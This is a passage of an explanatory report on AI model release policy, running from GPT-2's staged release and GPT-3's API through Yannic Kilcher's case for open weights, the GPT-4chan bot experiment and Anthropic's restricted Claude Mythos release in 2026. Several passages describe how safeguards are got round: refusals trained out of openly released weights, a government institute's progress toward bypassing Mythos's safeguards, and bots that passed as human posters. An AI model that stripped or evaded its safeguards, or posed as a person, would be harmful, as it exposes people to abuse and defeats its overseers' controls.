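OpenAI's monitoring was also limited. A developer cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded, whereas with API access, which OpenAI chose for GPT-3 in 2020, every request passes through the developer's servers. OpenAI couldn't reliably recognise GPT-2's text on other people's websites because its detector was weak. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The senior OpenAI member whom Shevlane interviewed recalled a colleague warning in April that the team had nowhere near enough research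 to make good decisions.

The finding is still some evidence against the more immediate fears. The 355-million-parameter model had been free to download for about six months, and readers found its text only moderately less credible than the full model's. If ordinary spammers had been eager to use such programs, some would probably have shared tools or instructions where OpenAI could find them. The finding is much weaker evidence about a government, which would have strong reason to hide its activity.

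## Kilcher's later case against closed models, and the record from 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI offered its successor, GPT-3, through an API and did not release the weights. This is the strongest evidence for the critics' 2019 prediction that withholding GPT-2 would lead to more closed research. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the API was "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

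### Why OpenAI chose an API for GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on about 50 times as much text. It could often do a new task after seeing a description and an example or two in the user's message. Readers generally couldn't tell its fake news articles from real ones, so OpenAI had better grounds for its worry about false news than it had in 2019.

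An API gave OpenAI much finer control than staged release had. OpenAI could read the text going in and out, vet developers before they built products on GPT-3, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Outside researchers could also study the model without holding a copy that might leak, which had been a problem with GPT-2.

OpenAI had commercial reasons too. An employee told Shevlane that the API began in early 2020 as an internal tool, and that staff soon realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and the employee mentioned "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Shevlane leaves open whether protection against misuse was the main purpose or a bonus. A company has to control access both to block abusers and to charge customers, so the choice of an API doesn't show which motive came first.

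The API kept a model from spreading much better than staged release did. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open equivalent, whereas copies had overtaken GPT-2 within months. Shevlane attributes the difference to scale, because few groups had the computers and engineers to train such a model. The 2019 argument that withholding was pointless because anyone could rebuild the model therefore didn't hold for GPT-3. But the need for these resources made the complaint about academics more serious. Shevlane contrasts GPT-3's 31 authors, all at OpenAI, with a leading 2014 language project that had five authors from a few universities.

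OpenAI also tried to avoid publicity this time by delaying the GPT-3 paper some months and publishing it without a blog post. The employee described the result as "a really big, dull paper". GPT-3 still became one of the most hyped AI systems, which shows that hype didn't require a warning about danger. Most of the hype came in July 2020, when early users of the API showed it writing working software.

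OpenAI kept its most capable models behind the API but continued to publish some weights. It released some for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, but none for DALL·E, the image generator it announced at the same time. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2.

### Kilcher's statements in 2022 and 2023

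Kilcher's recorded criticism of this policy dates from after GPT-3. The earlier of his two main statements is in a video about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of November 2022. The speaker is unnamed in the video's machine-made transcript, which is in a dataset on Hugging Face, but he reads out a sponsor's link ending in "Yannick".

In the video he complains about how little OpenAI had disclosed. The company had called one recent model an improvement on another without explaining how it made the improvement. He then goes through OpenAI's diagram of its development and deployment cycle, in which OpenAI trains a model, adjusts it to follow instructions, tests it, gives it to a small private group, studies how they use it, assesses the risks, and starts again with a newer model. Kilcher calls this "all fine and good" but objects that the cycle has no step for releasing the model, asking,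 "You ever getting that model?"

The joke reflects a real change. Staged release had ended with the public getting the weights, while the new cycle ended with work on the next model. However, Kilcher's own account of ChatGPT's safeguards also gives a reason to withhold the weights. He explains that a developer can't simply build a rule into a language model. The developer can only train the model on examples of refusing, or run a separate system that detects bad requests. A person with the weights can train the refusals away and leave out the separate system.

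He made a broader case in November 2023, in the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023). The host, Jon Krohn, described one camp that wanted dangerous models to stay proprietary so that somebody could control who used them, and another that wanted them open so that many people could look for the risks. Kilcher said history had nearly always favoured the open camp. He rejected the idea that "we" would control proprietary models, and said that "the proprietary will be able to control the rest".

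He gave two reasons to distrust the alarm about AI. The first was that large companies such as OpenAI wanted regulation because it would stop others from catching up, and he claimed that they drafted and lobbied for every major rule. The second was that commentators gained attention and money from extreme opinions, whether they predicted doom or just pointed out flaws in language models, and he thought listeners should adjust for this. He also found it strange that Facebook was becoming the most open company and OpenAI the most closed.

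As with the 2019 charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity, these interests are a good reason to check a warning but don't make it false. Judging claims by who profits from them would also count against the case for openness. Kilcher himself said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave its models away as a business strategy, since free models drive down the prices its competitors can charge. He also had his own interests as a YouTuber with more than 230,000 subscribers and the technology chief of DeepJudge, a company selling AI search to law firms.

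Kilcher gave no example of a law that the large companies had written, and "every" is too strong. Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to its competitor Anthropic, which also sells access to closed models, wrote in his newsletter in 2024 that he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or make it more expensive to deploy large open models. His view doesn't establish what Anthropic lobbied for, but it is evidence against the idea that everyone at such firms wanted rules to shut out competitors.

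Kilcher also didn't answer the strongest argument for secrecy in the interview. Asked about AI that might one day destroy people, he said he didn't know how to engage with the discussion because it turned into philosophy almost at once. According to show notes for an episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast by his friend and fellow commentator Tim Scarfe, both men doubted such risks and wanted models distributed widely so that more people could understand and constrain them. The notes add that regulation and oversight still matter. Because they summarise the two men's views together, they are weaker evidence of what Kilcher thinks than his own words.

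### OpenAssistant, an open alternative to ChatGPT

Kilcher also helped build what he thought was missing. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI had paid people to write good answers and rank the model's answers. It used the rankings to train a second model to score answers, and trained ChatGPT to get high scores. OpenAI had published the general method, but not the human-written answers or the rankings.

OpenAssistant, which started after ChatGPT came out, asked volunteers to supply such data through a public website. The team also trained chat models, and described the project in an April 2023 paper. Kilcher thought the data would outlast the models, because by then anyone could train a model fairly easily. He was the project's best-known face but called himself "mostly the noisemaker" and said others had done considerably more of the work.

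The project shows that volunteers could reproduce one expensive part of a closed product, but they still depended on companies for other parts. Hugging Face helped pay to make the models available, and some of the models were built on Meta's Llama, so those had to keep Meta's licence.

Kilcher's best argument for open weights was that outsiders use them in ways the developer would never think of. After OpenAI decided not to release DALL·E, hobbyists combined CLIP's published weights with other image software to make pictures from text. Kilcher said this whole line of work existed because OpenAI had withheld DALL·E. His example supports publishing weights, since the hobbyists needed CLIP, but it also suggests that withholding a model can lead people to invent substitutes.

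### GPT-4chan and Kilcher's own release practice

In June 2022, Kilcher had to make his own decision about what to release, and many researchers thought he got it badly wrong. He had further trained GPT-J, an open language model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, on a public dataset of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages. He called the result, GPT-4chan, "the most horrible model on the internet".

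He then used the model to run bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. The bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. According to The Gradient, users were confused at first but worked out from the number of posts that a bot was responsible.

When his video about the project came out on 3 June, Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face, code for running the model on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. He withheld the bots' code and offered the record of their conversations only to researchers who contacted him. The model's documentation warned of hate speech and strongly recommended against real-world use without strict limits.

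People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face restricted and then disabled access to it. By then others were sharing copies elsewhere. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, but that its feature for restricting access wasn't ready. Tunstall thought the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment, because the 4chan users involved hadn't agreed to take part. On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement called "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed.

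Kilcher asked his critics for a concrete case of harm, or even a likely harm that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple text-matching rule couldn't also cause. He told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that people on /pol/ expected bots and foul language. He later granted that publishing information never has exactly zero effect, but doubted that the effect was significant here. He said that most websites require logins that would have stopped his way of posting, and that even 4chan had blocked him.

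Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account, replied that the weights and code saved a person who could program but knew little about AI much of the work. He compared Kilcher's request for proof of harm to publishing a kit for making malicious software and declaring it safe a few days later. Kurenkov accepted that the model might help research on detecting hate speech, but thought Kilcher could have sent the weights to researchers on request, as he did with the conversations.

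Kilcher also pointed out that GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Kurenkov showed that this meant little, because all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could improve by answering more randomly. Kilcher said he had meant to expose a flaw in the test, but Kurenkov knew of no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way.

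Automated abuse on social media was one of the four misuses OpenAI had feared in 2019, and Kilcher carried out a version of it with an open model. He showed that one person could do it, though the project took about three months. His experience suggests that getting thousands of posts past a website's defences was at least as hard as writing them. Nobody measured how the posts affected readers, so there is little evidence for either his claim that they did little harm or his critics' claim that they strengthened the board's hateful culture.

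Kilcher's defence is stronger on the release of the weights, because both GPT-J and the dataset were already public. He saved other people time rather than giving them something they couldn't otherwise get. But he had no way to take the model back, and requiring an email form for access would have hindered the research very little.

### Jack Clark's second thoughts about GPT-2

In his June 2024 retrospective on GPT-2, Clark accepted several of the critics' points. He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list of misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The effects had also so far been smaller than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use was the mass production of low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI hadn't listed.

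Clark blamed part of the error on the team asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, when very few groups had that much skill and money. Misuse became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. This fits the GPT-2 period, when OpenAI found people discussing spam but no working tools for it. It also complicates the case for an API, since a simple, popular service attracts many more potential abusers than a file of weights, even if the company can monitor them.

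He also suspected that if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, fewer people would have built their own versions to prove it wrong. Accounts from the people who built them make this plausible, but nobody knows how many similar models would have appeared anyway.

Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often foresee its misuses, but are bad at predicting when they will happen and how severe they will be. He became more cautious about strict rules based on forecasts, partly because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still wanted governments to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, as OpenAI had proposed in its GPT-2 post.

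### Claude Mythos and the charge that history repeated itself

Less than two years later, in April 2026, Clark's company, Anthropic, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and companies that maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company feared that attackers would use the model to break into computer systems.

This time the developer presented much more evidence. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Fixing the flaws had become slower than finding them.

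| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Feared misuse | fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam | cyberattacks |
| Main evidence at the start | samples of fluent text | thousands of unknown software flaws |
| What outsiders got first | the weights of the smallest version | access for selected partners |
| What the public got later | the full weights, after nine months | a related model with cybersecurity blocked, after two months |

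Some experts still called it hype. Schneier said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport cited early independent tests in which Mythos looked like an existing Claude model tuned for a few benchmarks.

Results from Anthropic's partners count against both of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of an earlier version. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* also reports that the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than human testers. The partners had agreed to work with Anthropic, but Mozilla's engineers had to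 find and repair actual faults in their code. OpenAI had no comparable evidence for GPT-2.

Defenders did this work, and finding flaws is not the same as attacking anyone. But a model can turn a known flaw into an attack quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

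On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took this as proof that the alarm had been a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, all now at Anthropic, had co-written OpenAI's 2019 post. He accused them of repeating the same pattern for seven years: "scare, hype", and eventually "release". Kilcher is not known to have commented on Mythos.

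Marcus is right about the people and the order of events, and Anthropic had money at stake because it was preparing for a possible stock-market listing. But the June release didn't give the public what Anthropic had withheld in April. Separate programs pass requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity limits lifted, for its partners. It had also said in April that it hoped to offer such abilities widely once it had strong enough safeguards, so a later release doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

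A better objection is that the safeguards might fail. Outside testers found no general way around them in more than 1,000 hours, but the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access began to return the next day. These events bear on Kilcher's claim about who controls proprietary models.

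Kilcher had dismissed the idea that anyone outside the companies would control proprietary models, but in this case a government did. His worry about dependence looks better founded, since customers around the world lost access to the models for almost three weeks because of a decision they had no part in. With open weights, those customers could have kept using the models, but so could anyone the government wanted to stop.
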